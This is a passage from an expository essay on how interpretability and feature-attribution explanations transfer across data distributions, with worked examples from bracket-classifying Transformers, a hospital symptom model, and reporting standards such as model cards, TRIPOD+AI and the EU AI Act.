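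One simplified model kept only the directions along which the queries and keys varied most on 1,000 training strings. With four dimensions, it made nearly the same predictions as the original model on familiar patterns. On unfamiliar patterns their predictions differed considerably, although the original was still almost always right. Someone who studied the simplified model would have expected the original to generalize worse than it did. A direction along which the queries and keys vary little on the training strings can matter on other strings, for the same reason that a rare concept can be missing from an SAE's dictionary.

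Another simplification put all of a head's attention on its highest-scoring position. This requires no data, and it worked well on every test set except the one with deeper nesting. On that set, the simplified model was slightly more accurate than the original, so it gave too high an estimate of the original's accuracy.

Familiar patterns were also shorter than most training strings, so Friedman and colleagues divided the unfamiliar patterns by length to separate the effects of length and familiarity. They then trained larger models to predict the next character of Java code, and found similar gaps when they tested these models on other programming languages. The gaps varied with the type of prediction. Friedman and colleagues suggest that they may be larger when the model has to apply a precise rule, and smaller when many nearby characters help it guess.

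### Predicting unfamiliar behaviour from familiar data

Evidence from bracket strings is also favourable. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small Transformers to classify strings of a single bracket type as valid or invalid. Two rules fit the training data perfectly. The counting rule accepts a string if it has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The nesting rule also requires that closing brackets never outnumber opening ones at any point when the string is read from left to right. The unfamiliar test set contained 1,000 strings, such as ")(", that satisfy only the counting rule.

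Every model was at least 99% accurate on familiar strings, but 66 of them accepted all the unfamiliar ones and 28 rejected at least 90%. Another 18 accepted an unfamiliar string if its first bracket was an opening one, a rule that Li and colleagues had not planned for. These models didn't use that rule on familiar strings, where it would have produced many errors, so checking their answers there could not have revealed it. The unfamiliar strings lie outside the source's support, so the only question is which rule each model applies to them.

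Li and colleagues tried to answer this question by examining attention only on familiar strings. They looked for attention heads that distinguish positions where closing brackets outnumber opening ones from all other positions. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head rejected more than half of the unfamiliar strings. Of the models that rejected more than half, 68% had such a head.

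Li and colleagues also tested predictions on models they had held back. The scores below are AUCs, so 0.5 is chance:

| Basis for the prediction | Held-out models chosen at random | All models with one setting held out |
|---|---|---|
| Heads that track nesting | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings only | 0.95 | 0.54 |

A setting here is a combination of depth and weight decay, a technique that keeps weights small. A model's setting was the best predictor when the prediction rule had been fitted to models with the same setting, so there was no need to examine the model's internals. For models with new settings, only the internal evidence was still informative.

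The results were weaker in a second experiment, with 79 language models that turn English statements into questions. In the training data, moving the first auxiliary verb to the front always gave the same result as moving the main clause's auxiliary. Li and colleagues looked for a head that attends to the main clause's auxiliary. They report that 59 models had one, that 76% of these mostly followed the main-clause rule on unfamiliar sentences, and that 85% of all models that followed the rule had the head. That means about 45 of the 59 models with the head followed the rule, as did about 8 of the 20 without it. The head therefore helps predict which models follow the rule, but guessing that every model does would be right about two-thirds of the time.

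Li and colleagues then tested whether the heads cause the behaviour they predict. They removed any attention pattern by making attention uniform throughout each bracket model. Measured against the nesting rule, accuracy on unfamiliar strings fell in models with one type of nesting head and rose in models with another. In the second group, the heads seem to have suppressed the rule they helped to predict. Two other ways of removing the patterns gave the same result. For the question models, removing the heads changed performance by less than one percentage point on average.

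Li and colleagues found the suppression result after classifying heads by their behaviour on unfamiliar strings, but the predictions use heads classified on familiar ones. When heads are classified on familiar strings, removing their attention patterns tends to lower accuracy for both types. Part of the difference may arise because a quarter of the heads placed in the second group on familiar strings behaved differently on unfamiliar ones. The heads used for prediction may therefore support the nesting rule more often than the main result suggests.

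Other work finds that knowing the causes of a model's behavior helps predict that behavior. Li and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Huang and colleagues, *Internal causal mechanisms robustly predict language model out-of-distribution behaviors*, in which features with a causal role on familiar data predicted errors on unfamiliar data better than features without one. Li and colleagues also mention that Gurnee and colleagues (2026) used a language model's attention patterns to work out what input would mislead it, and then built that input.

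It isn't yet clear how well any of this works for a single large model. Li and colleagues could check their interpretation against hundreds of models whose behaviour on unfamiliar data they already knew, which the developer of a single model can't do. In *Position*, a call for research on how models develop during training, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) note that most circuit studies examine one model, often at a single point in training. They cite a study by Tigges and colleagues that found consistent high-level mechanisms across model sizes and stages of training, but also evidence that SAEs can learn different features when only the random starting values differ. So two internal explanations, like repeated runs of SHAP, could differ somewhat even if the data hadn't changed.

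### Two pathways for one behaviour

Removing the attention patterns lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, but often changed it substantially on unfamiliar ones. Across models, the two effects were only weakly correlated (0.24). Li and colleagues suggest that models contain backup pathways that compensate for the loss on familiar inputs but become unreliable elsewhere. If so, the lack of an effect on familiar data is weak evidence that a component does nothing.

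*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* uses a tiny network to show why backup pathways also make circuits ambiguous. The network's input is 0 or 1. Two components, A and B, both copy it, and the output is 1 if at least one of them is 1. To test a circuit, researchers set everything outside it to 0 and check whether the output stays the same. The circuit containing only A passes, as do the one containing only B and the one containing both, because either component is enough to reproduce the output. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't settle which one to choose, because A and B are interchangeable.

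In this example, more interventions identify the correct circuit. If researchers set A to 1 while the input is 0, the network outputs 1, but the circuit containing only B predicts 0, so that circuit is wrong. Setting B to 1 rules out the circuit containing only A in the same way, which leaves only the circuit with both components. In a large network, however, nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish the pathways.

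Suppose we change the example so that A responds to a keyword in the user's message, B responds to an instruction earlier in the conversation, and the keyword and instruction always occur together in the test prompts. A circuit containing only A matches the network on every test prompt. If 20% of new prompts contain the instruction without the keyword, the network outputs 1 on those prompts but the circuit predicts 0, so the circuit's fidelity drops to 80%. Setting B to 1 while the keyword was absent would have revealed this problem, but testing on more of the old prompts would not.

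### Probing networks that have learned nothing

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that interpretability methods have failures similar to one shown in a 2009 experiment. Researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to human emotions, because it made many comparisons without correcting for their number. Studies before the paper had found plausible probes, SAE features and circuits in networks with random weights.

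Its remedy is a hypothesis test. Researchers apply the same method to the trained network and to B networks with the same architecture and random weights. If k of the random networks score at least as well as the trained one, the p-value is

p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

With 20 random networks the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, so the test can be cheap.

The paper applied this test to three sets of probes, with 100 random networks for each. The first set used BERT's activations to predict whether film reviews were positive. These probes did much better than guessing at every layer, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random networks. The second set predicted parts of speech, and only the middle layers did significantly better than the random networks. The third set used a small language model's activations to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their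 names. The word embeddings, which represent words before any layer processes them, already gave an R² of about 0.45. With random layers, R² fell to 0.38 by the end of the network, and the final trained layers did significantly better than that.

A probe can be accurate even on a random network because the activations still carry information about the words. In film reviews, "masterpiece" usually goes with praise, and a probe can learn this from any network that preserves enough of that information. The probe's accuracy then reflects how words are used in the reviews, and it may not hold for texts that use the same words differently. The trained network may still represent sentiment even though it failed the test. Its advantage over random networks grew in the later layers, and a larger sample might have made that advantage significant.

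The test also addresses only one of the problems the paper raises, chance variation. The other three are that no explanation of the chosen kind fits well, that several incompatible explanations fit equally well, and that the measurement doesn't match the claim. When several explanations fit equally well, the explanation may not be identifiable, which in statistics means that even ideal data would not determine it uniquely. For example, the circuit containing only A and the circuit containing only B would each beat a random network, and confidence intervals around their fidelity would not help anyone choose between them. The paper therefore recommends reporting all the explanations that fit, together with the inputs and interventions used to obtain them.

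### Matching claims to experiments

Joshi and colleagues make a related argument in the language of causal inference. They want researchers to name the quantity they are estimating, the interventions that define it and the explanations that the evidence can't tell apart. They also want researchers to state when a conclusion should transfer to other data. They distinguish three levels of question, which they take from Judea Pearl:

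- Association: do certain activations occur when the model refuses a request?
- Intervention: does changing those activations change how often it refuses?
- Counterfactual: for one prompt on which the model complied, would a particular change have made it refuse?

Evidence for one level doesn't establish a claim at the next. The table gives some of their examples:

| Experiment | What it shows | Stronger claim | Evidence that would help |
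|---|---|---|---|
| A probe predicts a concept | The activations contain information about it | The model uses the concept | Changing the activations and measuring behaviour |
| An SAE reconstructs activations | One sparse dictionary fits | Its features are the model's concepts | Data in which the concepts vary enough to rule out other dictionaries |
| Replacing components changes the output | They can affect the behaviour | They are the mechanism | Tests of whether other pathways can do the same |
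| Adding a direction causes refusals | The direction can control refusal | The model represents refusal there | The same effect on other data, with few side effects |

Even the right type of experiment can give a misleading result if it uses the wrong mix of prompts, because the effect of an intervention is usually averaged over prompts. Suppose adding a direction to the activations raises the refusal rate by 60 percentage points for direct requests and by 10 points for requests framed as role-play. If 90% of the test prompts are direct, the average effect is 55 points. If users send equal numbers of each, it is 35 points. Researchers can calculate the 35-point figure without another experiment if they recorded the effect for each type of prompt and it stays the same within each type. They would need to test a third type of prompt separately.

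Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without extra supervision. This seems too strong for claims about a network's own components, because researchers can rerun the same prompt with one activation changed. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats full access to the system as an advantage that interpretability has over other sciences. Claims about human concepts, such as what the model would have done if it had considered the request harmful, are harder to verify because researchers must know which activations represent the concept and what should stay fixed when those activations change.

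### A pilot study of the claims in 50 papers

Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 papers to find out how often claims go beyond the experiments behind them. They graded each method and the wording of each claim on the three levels, and counted a gap when the wording was at a higher level than the method. Of the 185 claims they could score, 53.5% had a gap (95% confidence interval about 44% to 63%). The rate was almost the same in abstracts as elsewhere, and was highest for papers on finding circuits, at 64%.

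These figures depend heavily on which model grades the claims. The language model Claude Opus 4.5 made the original annotations with human oversight. When seven language models regraded the claims using identical instructions, the share with a gap ranged from 34% to 66%. Claude Opus 4.5 found gaps in only 42% this time. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the models' agreement was 0.66 for methods and 0.56 for claims, but only 0.11 for how confident they were in their grades. In the original annotations, Claude Opus 4.5 was less confident about claims with larger gaps, but because the models agreed so little on confidence, this pattern may be specific to that model.

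The size of the gap also depends on how the study classifies wording. The instructions put "encodes" at the counterfactual level, so a probing paper that says a model "encodes" a concept has a gap of two levels. But Joshi and colleagues' checklist for researchers gives "X encodes Y" as an example of a claim about association, which would leave no gap. Phrases such as "the circuit" may also just mean the circuit that the researchers found. Reclassifying claims whose gap came only from such conventions lowered the overall rate to 47%. Joshi and colleagues say that the study measures the risk of misreading and is not evidence that the findings are wrong. It doesn't measure transfer either, because a paper can describe an intervention accurately and still test it on only one kind of prompt.

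### The pragmatic view

Some researchers think this search for the right internal variables is the wrong goal. According to Joshi and colleagues, Nanda and colleagues (2025) propose choosing measurable tasks on which success would bring an ultimate goal closer, and judging methods by their results on those tasks. A probe that catches harmful requests is useful even if it doesn't read the concept that the network uses. This approach also avoids relying on measures such as reconstruction error, which is weak evidence of what an SAE has learned.

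Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a task is informative only if the task rules out explanations that would succeed on it but fail on the real goal. The formality probe has this flaw, because it detects honesty perfectly only until dishonest answers become formal. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* emphasizes usefulness, as the pragmatists do, but adds that a practical benchmark can also produce false discoveries if nobody compares the result with a random baseline or reports its uncertainty.

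This reply to the pragmatist is strongest when the tests are similar to one another but differ from the eventual use. A pragmatist can partly answer it by choosing varied tests. If a probe works on formal and informal answers, in several languages and with new users, that is direct evidence that it works in those conditions, even if nobody can say which internal variable it reads. But the pragmatist still lacks a reason to expect it to work in conditions that no test covered.

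The results from the bracket models partly support each side. The list of training settings was the best predictor in ordinary testing, but its predictions fell to near chance on unseen settings, as Joshi and colleagues would expect. The attention patterns kept more of their predictive power, but Li and colleagues had not established that these patterns caused the behaviour, and the general attention statistics predicted slightly better than the heads they could interpret.

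## Which distributions should be stated with an explanation, and how?

An attribution of 0.208 for the symptom is correct when a patient is compared with the hospital's other patients. It is too high for a comparison with the walk-in clinic's patients, and much too high for the disease under the stricter diagnostic criteria. Readers can't work this out from the number alone, so publishers should state the conditions under which an explanation holds. Woźnica and colleagues recommend that auditors specify which data an explanation should use, and suggest the training data as a good choice. That identifies the comparison group, but a reader at another clinic also needs to know how doctors defined the disease, where the patients came from and what the publisher assumed would stay the same.

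### A statement for the symptom model

Suppose the hospital trained its model on 10,000 adults it saw in 2025, in the same proportions as the source population in the running example. A full statement for one attribution could look like this:

| Entry | Symptom model | If this changes |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity explained | Marginal Shapley value of the symptom, for a patient who has it, in the model fitted in January 2026 | Recompute for the new model |
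| Scale | Log-odds: 2.05 (on the probability scale: 0.208) | Don't compare values across scales |
| Training population | 10,000 adults seen at the hospital in 2025 | Check the invariance below |
| Reference data | An archived file of the same patients, 26% with the symptom | Recompute with current patients |
| Region with enough data | Adults: 2,600 with the symptom, 7,400 without | Make no claim about children |
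| Base rate | 10% ill | Correct the probabilities |
| Label | Diagnosis under the 2025 criteria | Collect new diagnoses and retrain |
| Context | One hospital; family doctors refer the patients; a doctor checks for the symptom | Run the test before using the explanation |
| Assumed invariance | P(X∣Y): 80% of ill and 20% of healthy people have the symptom | Use neither the old model nor the base-rate correction without new evidence |
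| Test that would refute it | Yearly check of 200 ill and 200 healthy patients against these two rates | Investigate any significant difference |
| Recompute when | The share with the symptom leaves 19–33%, or the model, criteria or method of examination changes | |

The first entry shows that the number describes one fitted model, not the learning procedure or the disease. The reference entry points to a file because a summary of each variable would not be enough. In the heart-disease example, two files with nearly identical summaries gave different partial dependence curves.

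The hospital has to choose whether to assume that P(Y|X) or P(X|Y) stays the same, since both normally can't when the population changes. It chose P(X|Y) because the disease causes the symptom and the hospital expects prevalence to vary. A lender predicting default from income might choose P(Y|X) instead. Assuming neither is also legitimate, but the explanation then applies only to the place and period of the data until new outcomes are available.

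The choice of distribution affects how the hospital can collect data to check it. To check P(X|Y), the hospital can select patients by diagnosis, so it doesn't need to examine thousands of people to find 200 who are ill. But the check fails if doctors mainly test people who have the symptom, because the symptom will then look more common among the ill than it is. To check P(Y|X), the hospital can select patients by symptom, and testing mainly people who have the symptom wouldn't bias the result.

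Within the range of 19–33%, the log-odds attribution changes by no more than about 10%. The attribution is (1 − p) × 2.77, where p is the share of the reference group with the symptom, so it changes by 10% when 1 − p does. This happens when p reaches about 19% or 33%. A hospital that needs more precision can choose a narrower range.

For a language model, the context entry would list the types of prompts and users that researchers tested the explanation on. If the explanation is about the model's internal workings, the first entry would also name the interventions that define the quantity.

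### Using the statement when patients change

In the epidemic, 30% of patients are ill, so the base rate is out of date, but the assumed invariance still holds. The hospital can keep the log-odds attribution as a comparison with its 2025 patients, but it has to correct the model's probabilities and recompute the attribution on the probability scale. The share of patients with the symptom is now 38%, outside the stated range, so the hospital needs new reference data to make a comparison with this year's patients.

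The stricter criteria don't change the share of patients with the symptom, so the range doesn't reveal the problem. A reader can spot it only by comparing the current criteria with those in the label entry. If they differ, the hospital needs new diagnoses and a retrained model.

The walk-in clinic is outside the stated context because its patients refer themselves. If it runs the test, it will find that about 87.5% of its ill patients and 30% of its healthy ones have the symptom, so P(X|Y) has changed and the base-rate correction does not apply. The clinic can then use a random sample of diagnoses to show that patients with the symptom are ill about as often as at the hospital, after which it only has to replace the reference data.

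### Model cards, datasheets and TRIPOD+AI

Several existing documents cover parts of this statement. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed a record of one or two pages to accompany a trained model. The record covers context well because it describes intended and out-of-scope uses and breaks performance down by groups of people, instruments such as cameras, and environments such as poor lighting. Developers may give only basic details of the training data if the data are proprietary. Explanation methods are optional, and the record has no prompt for their reference data or for an assumed invariance.

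The base rate is also missing from the prompts, although some of the recommended measures depend on it. In an example card for a smile detector, older men have a much higher false discovery rate (the share of positive predictions that are wrong) than other groups. This rate depends partly on what share of the older men in the photographs are smiling. In the symptom example, a model that flags everyone with the symptom has a false discovery rate of 69% before the epidemic and 37% during it, although it flags 80% of ill people and 20% of healthy people in both periods. The smile detector's card also gives false positive and false negative rates, so a reader could calculate each group's base rate.

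*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) lists questions for people who create data sets. They cover the larger population, how the creators checked that the sample represents it, the sampling strategy, the collection period, the measuring instruments and the labels. The answer about sampling can help an analyst decide which distribution to assume stays the same. If researchers recruited fixed numbers of ill and healthy people, the base rate is artificial, but P(X|Y) may still match the population's. If they recruited people by symptom, P(Y|X) may match instead. A datasheet can't identify the reference data for an explanation, because the data set's creators usually don't know what models other people will train.

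Mitchell and colleagues want a new model card with each release, and Gebru and colleagues want a new datasheet with each version of a data set. In the epidemic, the patients change but the model and its training data stay the same, so neither rule would prompt an update.

*TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) updates TRIPOD, medicine's reporting guideline for prediction models, to cover machine learning. Researchers who follow it report the setting, the dates, who was eligible, how they defined the outcome and how many people had it. Readers can then calculate the base rate and compare the study's patients with new ones. But the guideline is for studies of how well a model predicts, so it largely omits the reference data used to calculate an attribution.

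### Duties under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 imposes duties on high-risk AI systems. These include the uses listed in its Annex III, such as credit scoring, and certain products covered by the laws in Annex I. Three of its articles are relevant here:

- Article 10 sets quality criteria for training, validation and testing data. The data must be sufficiently representative for the system's intended purpose and take account of the setting in which people will use it.
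- Article 13 requires the provider, who develops the system, to supply instructions for use. According to the definitions in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, these instructions cover the intended purpose, including "the specific context and conditions of use".
- Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that significantly affect them. As the text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* sets out, the deployer, meaning the organization that uses the system, must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

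Article 86 doesn't mention a comparison group. A bank could compare a rejected borrower with all applicants or with accepted ones, and in Merrick and Taly's loan example this choice determined whether income had any attribution. The duty to explain falls on the bank, but the provider often knows more about the training data. Providers could therefore put the statement in the instructions for use, where the bank would find it.

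| Document | Inputs | Outputs | Context | Main omission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model card | Evaluation data; training data if possible | Error rates and thresholds | Groups, instruments, environments | Reference data, base rate, invariance |
| Datasheet | Population and sampling | Labels | Place, period, instruments | The model and its explanation |
| TRIPOD+AI | Participants and predictors | Outcome definition and frequency | Setting and dates | Reference data |
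| AI Act, Article 10 | Representative data | Only through data quality | Intended setting | The explanation |
| AI Act, Article 13 | Specifications where appropriate | Accuracy | Intended purpose and conditions of use | Reference data, invariance |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Nothing specific | Main elements of the decision | Nothing specific | All three distributions |

Most of these duties don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed Articles 10 and 13. According to the official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, they will apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027 and to Annex I systems from 2 August 2028. The Omnibus made small changes to Article 10 but kept its main quality criteria, and did not amend Article 13 or Article 86.

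According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, a law firm's summary, the Omnibus doesn't change the dates of duties it doesn't specifically address. Article 86 would then have applied since 2 August 2026, the date that artificialintelligenceact.eu gives. But its practical effect before December 2027 is doubtful, because the right depends on a system being high-risk, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk are among those postponed. If a high-risk system is already on the market before the postponed rules take effect, the amended Act applies to its operators only if the design later changes significantly. The exception is systems intended for public authorities, whose providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030.

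Read literally, this exemption does not account for distribution shift. If a bank keeps using an old credit model while a recession changes its applicants, the model's design has not changed, so the shift alone would not bring the model under the new rules.

The AI Act would probably cover the symptom model as a medical device. Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026*, another law firm's commentary, confirms that medical devices stay in the high-risk regime, with a deadline of 2 August 2028. But Article 86 covers only Annex III systems, so it would give a patient no right to an explanation unless Annex III also listed the hospital's use of the model.

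### Context as audience, language and purpose

"Context" has another meaning in research on explanations. In *Explanation Beyond Intuition*, Merry, Riddle and Warren (2025) define an explanation as a representation of a model in some language, for an audience and a purpose, and call the language, audience and purpose its context. Their proposed test of whether a model is explainable requires someone to state what each part of the model does and how the parts combine, and to support each claim with evidence that the audience accepts.

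Merry and colleagues apply the test to PREDICT, a model that about a third of New Zealand's primary care practices use to estimate five-year risk of cardiovascular disease. One claim, based on the model's coefficient for age, is that each additional year of age raises the risk by about 7–8%. The claim would describe the model equally well in another country, but whether people's real risk rises by that much there depends on P(Y|X), which we can't infer from the coefficient. They acknowledge that a full and valid explanation of a model can be entirely wrong about the real world, so an explanation can suit its audience, language and purpose and still be out of date.

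The two kinds of context are connected because the purpose often determines the reference data. For example, a goalkeeper who wants to improve needs a comparison with the best goalkeepers. The audience determines how much of the statement to show. Merry and colleagues separate each claim from its evidence so that a patient can read the claim and a specialist can check the evidence. The hospital could likewise tell a patient, "Compared with the average for our patients in 2025, your symptom raised the model's estimate by 21 percentage points," and give analysts the full table.

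### Do people complete these documents, and do they help?

Publishing a template doesn't ensure that people fill it in. *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) found a substantial gap between the model card proposal and the cards that developers publish. In medicine, *Protocol for development of a reporting guideline (TRIPOD-AI)* cites many reviews which found that studies of prediction models often left out key information, including the target population, which a reader needs to tell whether a shift has occurred.

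The first TRIPOD checklist, published in 2015 with 22 items, was a response to this problem. In 2021, *Reporting of prognostic clinical prediction models based on machine learning methods* concluded that reporting in oncology still needed to improve. A checklist therefore isn't enough to produce complete reports, though reporting might have been worse without it.

Time is one obstacle. Merry and colleagues expect their explanations to take a long time to write and check, and suggest that most people will use a simplified version. Software could fill in the counts, dates and reference file in the symptom model's statement. But Gebru and colleagues oppose automating datasheets because they want creators to reflect on their data, and this argument also applies to the entries for labels and invariance. A program can't determine from the 2025 records whether doctors are about to change the diagnostic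 criteria.

Even a complete document may not change how readers judge a model. Mitchell and colleagues left how people interpret and use model cards to future research. To test the statement proposed here directly, researchers could give one group of doctors the symptom's attribution with the table and another group the attribution alone, then describe the epidemic, the new criteria or the walk-in clinic to both. They could count how many doctors in each group correctly keep, recompute or discard the attribution. Without such results, the case for the statement depends on what a careful reader could do with it, and busy readers may do much less.

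### Can anyone know the true distribution?

One objection is that nobody knows enough to state the distributions. The hospital has records of 10,000 people, but it doesn't know the distribution they came from and can't know who will arrive next year.

Most of the entries don't require this knowledge. The reference data are a file, so the attribution relative to that file is exact unless the software approximates it. When the distribution is uncertain, the hospital can state a range. If it knows only that between 20% and 32% of some other population has the symptom, the log-odds attribution relative to that population is between 1.89 and 2.22, which is precise enough for most uses.

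The objection holds for the link between inputs and outcomes in a future population, which no amount of source data can establish. The statement therefore presents the invariance as an assumption and names a test for it. Woźnica and colleagues similarly write that analysts using counterfactual explanations have to make assumptions and document them, because the distribution of hypothetical events is uncertain.

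The difficulty is greater for a general-purpose language model, because its developer may be unable to describe the training text or users' future prompts in detail. The developer can still list the prompts used to test an explanation, but cannot say whether the explanation holds for other prompts.

### Can a stated assumption give false comfort?

The other objection is that a formal statement can make a wrong explanation look safe, even if everybody follows the instructions. Suppose the hospital's test used only 40 ill patients instead of 200 ill and 200 healthy ones. The walk-in clinic runs it and finds the symptom in 35 of its 40 ill patients, or 87.5%, which doesn't differ significantly from 80% in so small a sample. The clinic concludes that P(X|Y) is unchanged. Because 38% of its patients have the symptom, it estimates that 30% are ill. It then raises the model's probability of illness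 for patients with the symptom from 0.308, which was correct, to 0.632.

A clinic with no statement would have correctly left the model alone. The remedy is to report the smallest change a test can reliably detect. With 40 ill patients, the test would usually detect a fall from 80% to 60%, but it would miss a rise from 80% to 87.5% about nine times in ten. The larger test in the table would very probably have detected the problem.

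Dishonest or careless statements are harder to prevent. Mitchell and colleagues concede that a model card's accuracy depends on the integrity of its creators, and they also recommend outside audits. Gebru and colleagues say that a datasheet does not prove what a data set contains. An auditor with access to the archived reference file could recompute the attribution but could not use the file to confirm that the hospital recorded its diagnoses correctly.

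However, omitting the statement doesn't remove the assumption. The clinic that left the model unchanged was assuming, without saying so, that P(Y|X) hadn't changed. If it did the same during the epidemic, the model's probabilities would be far too low, and no one would have a stated assumption to check.
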